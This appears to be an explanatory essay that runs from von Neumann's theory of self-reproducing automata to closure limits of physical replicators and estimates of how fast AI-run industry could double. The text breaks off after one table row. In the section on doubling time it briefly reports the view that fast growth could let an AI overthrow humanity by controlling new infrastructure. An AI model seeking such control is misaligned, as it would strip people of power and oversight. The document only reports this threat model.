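# Von Neumann's self-reproducing automata and self-replicating machines in AI futures

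## Von Neumann's theory of machines that build copies of themselves

A self-reproducing automaton is a machine, physical or simulated, that builds a working copy of itself and a copy of its description. The Hungarian-American mathematician John von Neumann (1903–1957) developed the first general theory of such machines and presented it in lectures in 1948 and 1949. He began a fuller manuscript in 1952, put it aside about a year later and died without finishing it. Arthur Burks, who had worked with him on early computers, edited the lectures and the manuscript, completed the design and published the result as von Neumann's *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966).

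Two arguments about advanced AI now use the theory. In one, AI and robots run an industry that builds more of its own factories and machines, doubling production in about a year or less. In the other, a civilisation settles distant galaxies by launching small probes that copy themselves from material they find on arrival. Both start from the claim that a machine can build its equal, which is less obvious than it may sound.

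### The puzzle

Von Neumann discussed self-reproduction in the last of five lectures at the University of Illinois in December 1949. He began with two observations that contradict each other. The first is that a machine tool is more complicated than the things it makes. To make an object, a machine must contain a complete plan of the object and the equipment for carrying out the plan, so it seems that the maker must always be more complicated than the product. Machines that build machines should then get simpler with each generation. The second is that living things produce offspring as complicated as themselves, and over evolutionary time their descendants have become far more complicated.

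Von Neumann used "complication" to mean how involved an object's operations are, though he admitted that he could neither define it properly nor measure it. He proposed that machines below some minimum level of complication can build only simpler machines, while those above it can build machines as complicated as themselves or more so. He needed an example to make this more than a suggestion.

Von Neumann first considered a workshop that examines any object, lists its parts and connections, and builds another. Such a workshop could also copy itself. But a working machine reacts when probed. The signals needed to identify one part may set off others, changing the original during the examination. Von Neumann suspected that self-examination would also run into logical paradoxes. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (Cotler, Hongler and Hudcová, 2025) cites small simulated loops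 by Ibáñez and colleagues that replicate by inspecting themselves, so his suspicion was too strong as a general rule. It still led him to a better design, in which the machine works from a description, a string of code that doesn't change while the machine reads it.

### The construction

φ(X) denotes the description of a machine X. Von Neumann pictured this description as a chain of rigid pieces, with a side piece attached for a one and none for a zero. Later authors usually call it a tape. Three devices use the description.

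- A is a universal constructor, a machine that can build any machine in a given class from a description, if it has a supply of parts. It takes φ(X) and builds X, using up φ(X) as it goes.
- B is a copier. It takes any description and turns it into two copies.
- C is a control unit, which switches the other two on and off.

When the combined machine receives φ(X), C first starts B, which makes a second copy of φ(X). C then starts A, which consumes one copy and builds X. Finally, C attaches the remaining copy to X and releases the pair, X + φ(X).

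The argument so far holds for any X, including A + B + C. So the machine (A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C) builds a copy of itself.

Burks noticed that with two copies of the description, the parent cannot reproduce again, because one copy is used up in the construction and the other goes to the offspring. A population grows only if B makes three copies, which leaves parent and offspring with one each.

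The argument can look circular, since C acts on X and X is then chosen to contain C. Von Neumann answered that he had specified A and B before mentioning this particular X, and had specified C in terms that fit any X, so he could then substitute the whole machine for X.

The threat of an infinite regress is more serious. If a machine must carry a complete plan of itself, the plan would seem to need a plan of the plan, and so on. In von Neumann's later manuscript, machines occupy squares on a grid. With the coding he used there, a machine that fills a rectangle of N squares needs a description at least 2N + 12 squares long, so the description cannot fit inside the machine it describes. Von Neumann avoided the regress by having the description, φ(A + B + C), cover the three working devices but not itself. A follows this string as instructions, and B copies it for the offspring without interpreting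 it. Living cells use DNA in the same two ways, and von Neumann had the scheme before anyone knew the structure of DNA.

He then added a fourth device, D, which can be any machine that A can build. A machine (A + B + C) that carries φ(A + B + C + D) builds (A + B + C + D) with the same description attached. Each later generation builds another D when it copies itself. The first offspring has a device that its parent lacked, which looks like a counterexample to the rule that a machine must be more complicated than what it builds. One could object that the parent already carried the description of D. Without a measure of complication, there is no way to settle whether D makes the offspring more complicated, but the offspring can certainly do something that its parent could not.

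D also gave von Neumann a simple account of mutation, in which most random changes do harm but some can be inherited without preventing reproduction. A random change to one element in the body of A, B or C usually stops the machine from reproducing; for example, C may fail to start the copier. If the change is in the description instead, the machine still builds an offspring, but a modified one. If the altered passage describes A, B or C, that offspring is usually sterile. If it describes D, the offspring has a different device, D′, reproduces normally and passes D′ on.

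This was closer to his real interest than copying for its own sake. The history *From Idea to Reality* presents self-reproduction and evolution as his means of getting machines complex enough to solve hard practical problems. It also quotes the physicist Freeman Dyson's 1979 judgement that what biologists had learned since 1948 tended to confirm von Neumann's view of evolution, in which organisms keep the same basic machinery and change the instructions. The last of von Neumann's five main questions was whether machines could evolve from simpler and less efficient types to more complicated and more efficient ones, but he left only a few remarks on it.

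### From floating parts to a grid of cells

Sayama points out in *Construction Theory, Self-Replication, and the Halting Problem* that the scheme works only if A can build A + B + C, a condition that is "by no means trivial". A steel constructor that can shape only wood will never copy itself, however good its description. Someone therefore has to choose a specific set of parts and laws and exhibit a constructor that works under them, which von Neumann tried to do twice.

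In June 1948 Von Neumann gave three lectures to a small group of friends at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, which Burks later reconstructed from notes and memories. The machine in these lectures floats on a surface among an unlimited supply of eight kinds of parts. Four kinds handle signals. One generates them, and the other three each have two inputs and pass on a signal under different conditions: one if either input is active, one if both are, and one if only the first is. The fifth kind is a rigid girder. A fusing part welds two others together, a cutting part separates them, and a "muscle" shrinks to zero length when stimulated, pulling things into contact. The machine identifies a part by touching it with two protruding sensors. A signalling part transmits a pulse, a girder does not, and a muscle contracts.

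Burks called this the kinematic model, since it deals with movement and contact and ignores force and energy. Von Neumann thought of adding a battery later. He never designed the machine in detail, and he conceded that assuming ready-made parts left out half of the problem, perhaps the more important half.

His friend the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam suggested a setting that would be easier to treat mathematically, the cellular automaton. It is a grid of cells, each in one of a limited number of states, which change in steps by a fixed rule that depends on neighbouring cells. Von Neumann chose an infinite grid of squares with 29 possible states for each cell. A cell's next state depends on its own state and those of the four cells that share an edge with it.

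Ten of the 29 states are stable until a signal arrives. One is blank, eight are wires (two types, each pointing in one of four directions), and one is a junction that can combine or split signals. Another eleven are the active versions of wires and junctions. A blank cell passes through the last eight while a short train of pulses turns it into a wire or a junction. Signals from one type of wire erase wires of the other type. A machine can therefore write and delete parts of its surroundings.

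In rough outline, the constructor in this world works from a description that gives the new machine's position, width and height and then the state of every cell in that rectangle. It extends an arm of wires to the site, sends pulses down it to set the cells, and pulls the arm back as it goes. It copies the description, attaches the copy, and sends a final pulse that starts the offspring. Every cell of the new machine must be in a stable state until then, since active cells could disturb work on their neighbours.

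The manuscript broke off before von Neumann had finished the unit that reads and writes the description, and it contained errors, some of which required considerable redesign. Burks judged that all of them could be corrected, supplied the missing parts, and concluded that the 29-state grid can hold a universal constructor, and a self-reproducing machine that can also carry out any computation. This is an existence proof, and von Neumann had said at the start that he would not try to show that the design was the smallest or the best. The proof also assumes that the surroundings are blank. Von Neumann wrote that if the growing structure meets another active one, the malfunctions are unforeseeable.

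For decades nobody could run the design. *From Idea to Reality* gives a 1955 estimate of about 200,000 cells for one machine with its description, far more than computers of the time could handle. Umberto Pesavento presented the first working version in *An Implementation of von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Machine* (1995). He and Renato Nobili used 32 states instead of 29, and the three extra states saved a lot of machinery by letting signals cross. The body of their machine has 6,329 non-blank cells within a rectangle of 97 by 170.

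The machine in Pesavento's 1995 demonstration carried the description of a simple loop of wires. It copied that description, built the loop and finished at step 449,127. Pesavento did not give the machine its own description because the run would have taken too long. That description fills 145,315 cells, and one full replication needs about 63 billion steps, or two years at a thousand steps per second. With faster simulation methods, the machine has since completed a full replication in minutes on a desktop computer. In 2008 William Buckley published a replicator that works under von Neumann's original 29-state rule.

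### What counts as self-reproduction

Von Neumann proposed that self-reproduction should require heritable mutation as well as copying. This requirement excludes a growing crystal, which reproduces under a naive definition because it turns surrounding material into more crystal. Von Neumann remarked that nobody is willing to call a crystal self-reproducing. It fails his test because it has no separate description that could change in one place and pass the change on.

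Formal definitions have had trouble making the same distinction. The mathematician Edward Moore proposed that a pattern on a grid reproduces itself if it eventually produces any chosen number of separate copies. Cotler and colleagues note that a single black cell spreading over a white background meets this definition. Researchers call such cases trivial replication. Cotler and colleagues require the copied pattern to change over time, which excludes the spreading cell, but they offer this condition only as a minimum, not a full definition.

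Programs that copy themselves are harder to classify. Thomas Ray wrote one for a virtual computer called Tierra and let its descendants mutate and compete for memory and processor time. They diversified, and some became parasites on others, so heredity and selection were clearly at work. But the host system did the construction by allocating memory and executing instructions, and no program built a processor. By the definition used here, Ray's programs copied a description but not the machine.

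The same goes for a quine, a program whose output is its own source code. Sayama observes that quines commonly rely on von Neumann's trick of using an embedded description twice. But a quine stops after printing text, whereas the machine a self-reproducing automaton builds starts building a copy of itself.

In 1984 Christopher Langton found a much smaller case that does meet the definition. His loop has 86 cells in an eight-state cellular automaton. Instructions circulate around the loop and out along an arm, which grows, turns left three times and closes into a second loop with the instructions inside. The loop both follows its description and copies it. It can build little besides loops like itself, and it has no place for an arbitrary D. Langton concluded that a machine need not be able to compute everything, or build everything, to copy itself. Others have since reduced the size to 12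 cells and then to five.

Von Neumann's universal constructor passes all of these tests and can also make things other than copies of itself. It is the version that matters for arguments about industry, where machines would copy themselves in order to make more of some useful product.

### What the proofs leave open

Von Neumann guessed that the minimum level of complication, counted in parts of one or two dozen simple kinds, was "in the millions", but said he had no good estimate. That figure is far too high for copying alone, since Langton's loop copies itself with 86 cells. The comparison is not quite fair, because a cell with eight or 29 possible states is a different sort of part from a girder, and because von Neumann had in mind machines whose descendants can become more complicated. The threshold for those machines remains unknown. The simulated constructors suggest that a general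 builder can be much smaller than he guessed, at least where cells are in unlimited supply and never break.

Cotler and colleagues proved that a system can be able to carry out every computation (Turing-universal) without supporting self-reproduction, contrary to a natural assumption. Their counterexample is a cellular automaton made of a single line of cells, along which many computing "heads" can move, reading and writing as they go. One head on its own can run any program, but two heads that come close to each other both halt. Each head also leaves an arrow on every cell it visits, and a head that runs into another's arrows halts too. A head can fill its own territory with copies of any text, including a full description of itself, but it can't make a new head or use an existing one, so non-trivial self-replication is impossible in this automaton.

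In the same paper they proved that a stricter kind of universality, the ability to imitate every other cellular automaton of the same dimension cell by cell, does guarantee self-replicating machines. It is still unknown whether some familiar systems, such as Rule 110, contain self-replicators. Rule 110 is a very simple one-dimensional automaton that can carry out any computation, and they conjecture that it does contain them.

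A machine that can copy unlimited information cannot necessarily copy itself. Whether it can depends on the parts and laws of the world it is in, and Burks's proof covers one artificial world. Self-reproduction is possible in the physical world, since bacteria do it. Von Neumann's theory adds a design for a general builder that can make a different product when only the description it is given changes.

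### The arithmetic of doubling

How fast a population of such machines grows depends on whether each one keeps building after its first copy. In the manuscript, von Neumann distinguished two arrangements. In the first, each machine builds one copy and then stops, so after n generations there are n + 1 machines and only the newest is still building. In the second, every machine keeps building. If every copy takes the same time to make, the population doubles each period, and one machine becomes 2ⁿ after n periods.

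If each machine builds one copy of itself every six months, the number of machines doubles every six months. One machine becomes 1,024 after five years, 1,048,576 after ten and a little over a billion after fifteen. A single machine whose products cannot copy themselves would make twenty in ten years. Starting with a thousand self-copying machines instead of one would bring the total past a million only about five years sooner.

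A stock that grows continuously at a steady annual rate g doubles in 0.69/g years, where 0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2. At 3% a year, it doubles in 23 years, and doubling in one year requires a g of 69%. The formula applies to single machines, factories or a whole economy. Von Neumann had separately written a model of economic growth in which output goes back into production.

Doubling cannot continue indefinitely in his grid. Signals travel at most one cell per step, so after t steps all the descendants of one machine must lie within an area that grows as t², or a volume that grows as t³ in three dimensions. Repeated doubling eventually exceeds either limit. Failed copies slow growth much sooner. If only half of the copies work, each period multiplies the population by 1.5 instead of 2. Twenty periods then yield about 3,300 machines, and reaching a million takes 35 periods.

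## What a physical self-replicating machine needs

Von Neumann imagined a machine floating among finished parts, and he admitted that this left out half of the problem. The machine also needed no fuel. A machine made of metal has to get parts and energy from somewhere, and it wears out.

How hard it is to supply the parts depends on what counts as a part. Von Neumann warned that choosing parts that are too large defines the problem away. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982), the report of a NASA summer study, gives an extreme case, a robot that only has to insert a fuse into another, otherwise complete robot. The first robot does produce a working copy of itself, but whoever built the second robot did nearly all the work.

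### Closure

Closure is the share of a replicator's parts, energy and instructions that it can supply for its copy without outside help. A factory could make all its parts and still depend on a power line, or on operators who steer it by radio. For parts alone, Freitas and Gilbreath ask whether the factory can make every kind it contains, make enough of them, and make them fast enough.

Closure also depends on what the surroundings supply. In the 1950s the British geneticist Lionel Penrose and his son Roger made wooden blocks with hooks. Shaking loose blocks in a tray never linked them. But if someone added a pair that was already hooked together, its tilt brought neighbouring blocks into position, and more shaking produced more pairs of the same kind. The pairs copied only the way they were linked, and the blocks themselves had to be supplied ready-made.

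In *Self-Replication and Self-Assembly for Manufacturing*, Ewaschuk and Turney (2005) simulated a more elaborate version. Small machines of four types drift in a liquid, line up along an existing chain and form a second chain, which breaks away. When free machines run short, the chains fold into polygons and join into a mesh. The user sets the shape of the mesh by choosing the order of types in the first chain. This is a kind of manufacturing, but it again starts from finished components, whereas a factory on the Moon would have to start from rock.

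Partial closure limits how fast a factory can grow. If a factory has 95% closure by mass, 5% of each copy comes from outside, so each imported tonne supports 1/0.05 = 20 tonnes of new machine. With closure c and imports capped at I tonnes a year, the factory can add at most I/(1 − c) tonnes a year.

Suppliers can limit the growth of a factory that makes only 95% of its own mass and imports the rest. If it starts at 100 tonnes, doubles every year and can import at most 100 tonnes a year, it would reach 3,200 tonnes after five years. Doubling again in the sixth year would take 160 tonnes of imports, so the factory could add only 2,000 tonnes a year from then on, however fast its machines work. After ten years it would reach 13,200 tonnes instead of 102,400. Raising closure to 99% would postpone the limit by only two years. To keep doubling, the factory would need full closure or a supplier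 that grows as fast as it does.

Measuring closure by mass can make a factory seem more self-sufficient than it is. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004), a survey of the field, quotes the engineer George Friedman as saying that a lunar project with 96% closure would need only one twenty-fifth as much material shipped from Earth. But making a few ounces of microchips takes many tonnes of equipment, so chips top everyone's list of parts to import. Importing them works well while there is a supplier. If the supplier disappears, the factory stops, even if it can make 96% of its mass itself.

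Each machine added to make a missing part has parts of its own, which the system may also be unable to make. If each part requires r further parts on average, a list of N parts grows to N + rN + r²N and so on. For r below 1, the total is N/(1 − r), which is twice the original list at r = 0.5 and ten times at r = 0.9. At r = 1 or more, the list grows without limit.

Freitas and Merkle argue that full closure must be possible, since the factories of the United States, taken together, make more factories. Factories don't make the people who run them, but Freitas and Merkle argue that a system which produces all of its own structure is self-replicating, whoever controls it. That definition is reasonable, but it doesn't settle whether machines could do the people's work, or how small such a system could be. Ford's River Rouge complex near Detroit once made nearly every part of its cars, starting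 from the company's own ore, coal and rubber. But a self-replicating plant would also have to make its own machinery, which has many more parts than a car. In 1982, Freitas and Gilbreath wrote that the minimum size of a self-sufficient machine economy was unknown.

### A factory that starts from rock

The best-known attempt at a design came from a 1980 NASA summer study. It grew out of a 1979 NASA workshop that considered making a million tonnes of solar cells on the Moon. According to Freitas and Merkle, the workshop estimated that 100 tonnes of ordinary machinery would take 6,000 years to do this, while 100 tonnes of self-copying machinery would take less than 20. The summer study's leaders had meant to avoid self-replication as too controversial, but NASA's head, Robert Frosch, insisted on it, and four participants broke away to form their own team.

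The team imagined a 100-tonne "seed" that lands on the Moon and unfolds into a disc 120 metres across. Paving robots melt the soil into basalt slabs for a floor. Mining robots dig a ring-shaped pit around the factory and carry the soil inside, where chemical plants extract the useful elements. Other machines cast and cut parts, robots assemble them, and a roof of solar cells supplies 1.7 megawatts. In one working year the seed would make another 100 tonnes of its own components.

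The team chose both that year and the mass as trial values, then estimated how much machinery would be needed to work at that pace. The estimates ranged from 63 to 146 tonnes, so the design is at least self-consistent. But the range for the parts-making section alone was 137 kilograms to 20.4 tonnes, and Freitas and Gilbreath call the numbers "only crude estimates".

They write that output could reach about a million tonnes a year in just ten years, but their own table gives 51,200 tonnes with simple doubling. The million comes from a second case, in which all existing units work together on each new one, so that N units finish the next in 1/N of a year. This multiplies the stock by about 2.7 a year instead of 2, but it assumes that a building job can be divided perfectly among any number of machines. In the same table, ten working years take twenty calendar years.

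The study's analysis of chemical elements is more useful. For each element n it defines an extraction ratio, the kilograms of soil needed per kilogram of finished factory:

Rₙ = Oₙ / (Eₙ × Iₙ)

Here Oₙ is the element's share of the factory, Iₙ is its share of the soil, and Eₙ is the fraction that the chemical plant recovers, which the team set at 0.93. Iron makes up 13.2% of the soil, so a factory that is half iron needs about 4 kilograms of soil per kilogram of factory to supply its iron. Carbon makes up only 104 parts per million, so if the factory were 1% carbon, it would need about 103 kilograms of soil per kilogram of factory to supply its carbon. Because all the elements come from the same soil, the one that is scarcest relative to need determines how much soil the whole factory requires.

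The team's lunar design used 18 elements and reached full closure at a ratio of 45. A factory with the 84-element composition of American industry would need a ratio of 2,984. In every factory composition the team tried, closure passed 90% at a ratio between 2 and 14. Because nearly all of the digging goes into the last 10% of closure, the team suggested importing 5–10% from Earth, at least at first, and designing the factory around common elements.

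These percentages cover only chemical elements, and a factory can have all the right elements and still be unable to make a ball bearing. The report also mentions 90–96% closure for space factories, but that figure comes from earlier studies of plants that made other products rather than copies of themselves.

The team proposed to work up to the full problem in four phases on Earth. In phase A, a robot arm assembles a duplicate of itself from supplied parts, and the duplicate must then build another to prove that it can reproduce too. In phase B, the arm also makes other useful things. In phase C, the system receives metal bars and sheets instead of parts, so it must make its parts and the machines that make them. In phase D, it receives only ore and soil. NASA's next leadership did not fund the programme.

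A later lunar plan, *Bootstrapping Space Industry*, begins with machines that cannot fully copy themselves and raises closure over several generations. In its simple model, people land as little as 12 tonnes on the Moon over about 20 years and at first operate the equipment from Earth. The industry ends up with between 156 and 40,000 tonnes of equipment, depending on how fast manufacturing grows, which is highly uncertain.

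### Printers and modular robots

RepRap, an open-source 3D printer first built in 2007, is the most familiar machine that makes a large share of its own parts. The RepRap project puts that share at 70%, but the figure depends on how parts are counted. Printed plastic pieces made up 48% of the components in the first two models. Jones, Haufe and colleagues (2011) also point out in *RepRap* that closure depends on what one accepts as raw material. The printer starts from plastic made in a chemical plant.

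The project calls the remaining parts "vitamins", after the nutrients that an animal must eat because its body cannot make them. RepRap's *Vitamin* list includes motors, microcontrollers, wiring, power supplies, bolts and grease. *Towards a self manufacturing rapid prototyping machine* describes a redesign that would raise the self-made share to 67% in the near future, and new print heads for resin, conductive alloy and flexible polymer that could raise it to 94%. Motors, the heating element and some electronics would still come from outside, and a person would still assemble the printer. RepRap's designers intended people to assemble and maintain the machines and get useful goods in return.

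Modular robots, by contrast, can do the assembly but make none of the parts. In *Science News*, Weiss described a Cornell University robot made of cubes with electromagnets. It twists and bends to build a copy of itself from other cubes that researchers place within its reach. It partly meets phase A, but with very large parts.

A more recent example is 2025 work led by Philippe Wyder at Columbia University. The robots are built from bars that have magnetic ends and can lengthen and shorten. Columbia Engineering's *Robot Metabolism* describes how loose bars joined into flat shapes, which then folded themselves into three-dimensional robots. One robot, a tetrahedron, picked up an extra bar and used it as a walking stick, which raised its downhill speed by more than 66.5%. These machines grow and replace their own pieces, but they do not make the components inside each bar, which FT Chinese's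 *Can we make robots that eat other robots?* lists as two motors, a chip, magnets and batteries.

### Building with molecules

Chips and motors are hard to make partly because each needs its own specialised factory. In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, the American engineer Eric Drexler proposed avoiding this with an "assembler", a device that would hold reactive molecules in exact positions and bond them together one at a time. If one kind of device could build almost any structure from a few simple chemicals, the list of parts would be short and closure would be much easier.

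Freitas and Merkle quantify the advantage. A chip-making machine weighing several tonnes and making one chip a minute would need about 24 days to produce its own mass in chips. Drexler's design for a molecular arm has about 4 million atoms in some 50 parts. If the arm could place a million atoms a second, it would handle its own mass in about 4 seconds. The comparison favours the arm because the arm exists only as a design and because the figures leave out the equipment needed to purify its chemicals, power it and control where it places each atom.

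Drexler himself raised the danger, later known as grey goo, that assemblers able to use whatever materials they find could multiply like bacteria and consume the living world. In terms of closure, such a machine would have to get all its materials and energy from the wild and carry all its instructions with it, which makes it far harder to build than an assembler that people supply.

The chemist Richard Smalley argued in 2001 that neither kind could work. To control a reaction, he said, a device would have to hold every atom involved, and there is no room for that many "fingers". The fingers would also be made of atoms and would stick to what they carried. Drexler replied that his design had no such fingers, because a tool would bring one reactive molecule to a chosen spot and let ordinary chemistry form the bond. He cited ribosomes, the molecular machines that build proteins in cells, as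 proof that something similar works. Smalley answered that such biological machines need water and can make only a limited range of materials.

Drexler had the stronger argument about fingers, since the objection was to a device he had not proposed. But ribosomes show only that molecular machines can build proteins. Experiments are needed to determine whether machines could build hard, dry structures as reliably, and no one has built a general assembler.

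In 2004 Drexler and Chris Phoenix argued that molecular manufacturing does not need free-living replicators. Small machines fixed in place inside a factory could build the parts of a larger factory, using prepared chemicals and instructions from outside. Capacity could still double repeatedly, but no component could operate on its own. Low closure, which is a handicap on the Moon, therefore makes this design safer. Drexler and Phoenix thought that building a runaway replicator would have to be a deliberate and difficult project, and they considered misuse of the factories a more pressing concern.

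### Energy

The energy payback time of a power source is the time it takes to generate as much energy as was used to build it. If this is T years, and all the energy goes into building more of the same source, the supply cannot grow faster than 1/T a year. With a payback time of one year, the growth rate g is at most 1 and doubling takes at least 0.69 years, or about eight months. Improvements elsewhere cannot raise this limit, because it already assumes that energy is the only constraint.

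Today's large solar installations take about a year to generate as much energy as was used to build them. Estimates from 2026 put this time at about 40 days for oil and gas extraction and 30 days for electricity generation in an economy where robots do all the work and equipment runs almost without pause. If the same economy ran entirely on electricity from present-day solar panels, the time for electricity generation would be 1.6 years. Fossil fuels would therefore allow faster growth for a while, but they would emit enormous amounts of carbon dioxide.

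Much of a solar panel's mass is there to keep it working for 25 years, which is unnecessary in a system that doubles every few months. A panel could instead be a plastic film of 100 grams per square metre, with light-absorbing layers half a micrometre thick, built to last one year. Making a square metre would take about 4.1 megajoules. In a sunny place, it would deliver about 40 watts, averaged over day and night, and so generate as much energy as it took to make in about 28 hours.

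Cables, converters, batteries and 1,000 kilometres of transmission line raise that to about ten days. With production delays and the energy needed to build the factories included, the power system could still double in about 16 days. This design exists only on paper and relies on a type of solar cell that nobody yet makes at commercial scale and a battery catalyst that has lasted only hundreds of hours in tests. Energy is only one limit, as robots and chips have longer supply chains and may well be slower to multiply.

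A first design might need a lot of energy. Running at 1.7 megawatts for a working year, the lunar factory would use about 540 megajoules for each kilogram of its copy, roughly seven times the energy needed to produce a kilogram of aluminium today.

Thermodynamics also sets a minimum on the heat a replicator must give off. The physicist Jeremy England showed in 2013 that this minimum rises the faster the replicator copies itself relative to how fast the copies fall apart. For factories, the energy needed for materials far exceeds this minimum.

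### Errors and wear

If a description has L symbols and each one is miscopied with probability e, the copy is perfect with probability (1 − e)ᴸ, which is close to exp(−eL) when e is small. For a billion symbols, an error rate of one in a billion gives a perfect copy only 37% of the time. An error rate of one in a trillion gives one 99.9% of the time. Freitas and Gilbreath estimated that describing their lunar factory would take about 272 billion bits. At that length, an error rate of one in a trillion gives a perfect copy 76% of the time. Replicators can have much shorter descriptions, often under a million bits, according to Freitas and Merkle.

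Error-correcting codes solve this problem for data. The simplest code keeps three copies and takes a majority vote on each symbol. If each copy of a symbol is wrong one time in a billion, independently of the others, two of the three are wrong about three times in 10¹⁸. The chance of any error in a billion symbols is then about three in a billion. Practical codes do as well with much less duplication. All these codes work because each symbol has only a few permitted values, so a damaged symbol can be restored exactly and errors do not build up from one generation to the next.

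In 2015 the physicist Chiara Marletto generalized this using constructor theory, which expresses the laws of physics as statements about which transformations are possible. She concluded that accurate self-reproduction is possible under laws that contain no ready-made design for living things, provided they allow digital information to exist. Under such laws, the replicator must work from a description, as von Neumann's does. Her result concerns what physical law permits and does not give the size, cost or speed of any actual machine.

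Hardware is harder to protect than digital data, because a worn bearing cannot be reset to the nearest permitted value. Von Neumann's scheme gives some protection, because a machine builds its offspring from the description and so does not pass on its own worn bearing directly. But the parent cuts the new bearing with its own tools. If those tools are worn, the new part will be wrong too, and gauges that have drifted in the same way will not detect the error. A physical replicator therefore has to inspect, repair and recalibrate itself, and it must also be able to make the equipment for doing so. *From Idea to Reality* points out that von Neumann's design included no system for maintaining itself.

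In the fourth of his Illinois lectures, von Neumann asked how reliable components must be if a single failure ruins the whole system. He assumed a brain has 10¹⁰ neurons, each active ten times a second for 60 years, which gives about 2 × 10²⁰ events. For the brain to last a lifetime, the error rate per event would have to be about 0.5 × 10⁻²⁰. A computer of his day, with 5,000 vacuum tubes, would need a rate of 10⁻¹³ just to run for seven hours. He doubted that tubes or neurons were nearly that reliable.

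Von Neumann concluded that organisms must handle errors differently from computers. Engineers designed computers to stop at the first error, because a person can find one fault but struggles with several at once. He thought that an organism that worked this way would not last a millisecond. Organisms instead keep going, ignore faults that do not matter, route around those that do, and repair them later if they can. He suspected that this requires parts with considerable independence, several of which can take control in an emergency, and that such parts can also end up working against each other.

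## How fast fully automated industry could double

Today's industry as a whole can make more of everything it needs except workers, whose numbers grow by about 1% a year. The independent researcher Carl Shulman argues that AI would remove this limit and that physical production could then double in less than a year. He made the case in interviews with Dwarkesh Patel in June 2023 and, a year later, with 80,000 Hours in *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*.

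### Shulman's argument

The argument needs four premises:

- AI can do all the cognitive work that people do, including research, engineering and management.
- Robots controlled by AI can do all the physical work.
- The owners of the machines reinvest much of the output in more machines.
- At least some governments allow the building.

If machines do both kinds of work, the whole industrial system replicates itself, and no robot has to build another on its own. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse describe replication this way in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025).

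Labour matters so much because extra machines without extra workers add little output. A standard formula for output is Y = KᵅL¹⁻ᵅ, where K is capital (machines and buildings), L is labour and α is the share of income that goes to the owners of capital. If α is a quarter, doubling capital without adding workers raises output by only 19%. If robots do the work, factories can make labour as well as capital. Doubling both doubles output, and growth can continue at a steady rate while materials, energy and space last.

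The change could also come gradually. In the model in *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), production generates data, the data let machines take over more tasks, and the extra output pays for more machines. Growth can accelerate without limit if both data and capital accumulate, but stays finite if only one does.

Shulman expects people to do the physical work at first. Workers with a phone and a headset could follow an AI's instructions while car factories switch to making robots. The machinery that the world's car industry makes each year weighs about as much as a billion human-sized robots.

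In 2023 he estimated that the number of robots could double in less than a year at first, and later in months. In 2024 he added that, with better technology, the energy supply could double in about a month. He thought it more likely than not that such a transition would at least clearly begin within 20 years.

The doubling time matters to Shulman because it determines how long people have to react. If AI went from doing a small part of economic work to doing nearly all of it in two years instead of twenty, governments would have little time to negotiate treaties or set up ways to enforce them. Fast growth also widens the gaps between countries. Industry that doubles every month grows 4,096-fold in a year, so a country that started a year late might never catch up. Even with yearly doubling, a two-year lead means four times the production. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar add in Forethought's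 *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) that fast growth could let an AI overthrow humanity sooner, since many ways of doing so depend on controlling new physical infrastructure.

### Payback time and doubling time

In Shulman's example, a $50,000 robot that does work worth a few hundred thousand dollars a year pays for itself in months. He told Patel that this financial return would diverge from the rate at which the machines can physically multiply.

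Forethought gives the example of a robot that costs $100,000. American manual workers earn about $40,000 a year. The robot could do three times as much as one of them by working day and night, and expert AI control could double that, so its work would be worth $240,000 a year. It would pay for itself in five months.

But the price of a robot includes only a small part of the cost of the factory, because the maker spreads that cost over perhaps ten years of production. To double the number of robots in one year, the robots would have to build new factories for that year's output, and the factory cost per robot would rise about tenfold. Finishing a factory in weeks instead of a year or two would cost even more, if it were possible at all. These problems mostly disappear at a doubling time of two years. In two years a robot would do $480,000 worth of work, nearly five times its price, and the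 factory cost per robot would rise only fivefold. Davidson and Hadshar therefore estimate a doubling time of one to two years. They then cut this to about a year, assuming that half the cost of a robot now pays for human cognitive work that AI would do almost for free.

The $240,000 is also based on today's wages. As robots multiplied, the price of their work would fall, while each new robot would need as much steel and machining as before. Payback time is therefore a poor guide to how fast the physical stock can grow.

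Another estimate in the article does not use wages. In 2022, American manufacturers used $5.4 trillion of physical capital to add $2.6 trillion of value, so they would need about two years (5.4/2.6) to produce output worth as much as their capital. If each new machine went straight to work, compounding would shorten this to about 1.4 years. Davidson and Hadshar expect AI management to make factories two to four times faster, which would reduce the time to a year or less. The two-year figure comes from national accounts, but the speed-up is a guess. Davidson and Hadshar call the article a rough research note, and its appendix concludes with "a few years", while the main text gives about one.

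### The growth rate of a whole economy

Manufacturers also depend on mines, power stations and railways, which have capital of their own. Von Neumann's growth model, published in German in 1937 and in English in 1945, can include all of it. The model describes an economy that makes goods out of other goods, and it gives the fastest rate at which they can all grow together. Workers enter the model only through the goods they consume, and industry can have as many of them as it needs, which was unrealistic for people but would suit robots.

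Suppose steel is the only good and the machines that make it are made of steel too. A stock of 100 tonnes of machines makes 120 tonnes of steel a year. Production uses up 30 tonnes, and 10 tonnes replace worn-out machines. The remaining 80 tonnes become new machines, so the growth rate is 80/100 = 0.8 a year and the doubling time is 0.69/0.8 years, or about ten months. If people take half of the 80 tonnes for their own use, growth falls to 0.4 a year and doubling takes about 21 months.

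Delays slow growth too. If new machines take six months to enter service, the machines that start work today came from the smaller economy of six months ago. The growth rate g must then satisfy g = 0.8 × exp(−0.5g), which gives about 0.59 a year, or a doubling time of 14 months.

With many industries, the equation becomes

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Here x lists the output of every industry. A gives the inputs that each industry uses up per unit of output, D gives the replacements for what wears out, and B gives the capital that each industry needs. The von Neumann growth rate is the largest g at which every industry's output can cover all three uses.

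Damon Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, applied this method to US government tables for 2017, which record purchases among about 400 industries. In his model, robots and computer chips replace workers. A $30,000 robot that replaces a $30-an-hour worker around the clock pays for itself in six weeks, but the whole economy needs about a year to double because robots and chips are a small part of what it has to copy. Making them ten times more expensive has little effect on the doubling time.

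The table gives results from the detailed calculations. The calculations for 2017 methods assume average delays of six months for structures and one month for equipment, and they double the capital needed for mining and fuel extraction.

| Assumptions | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 methods, factories at the pace they could sustain in a national emergency | 0.59 | 14 months |
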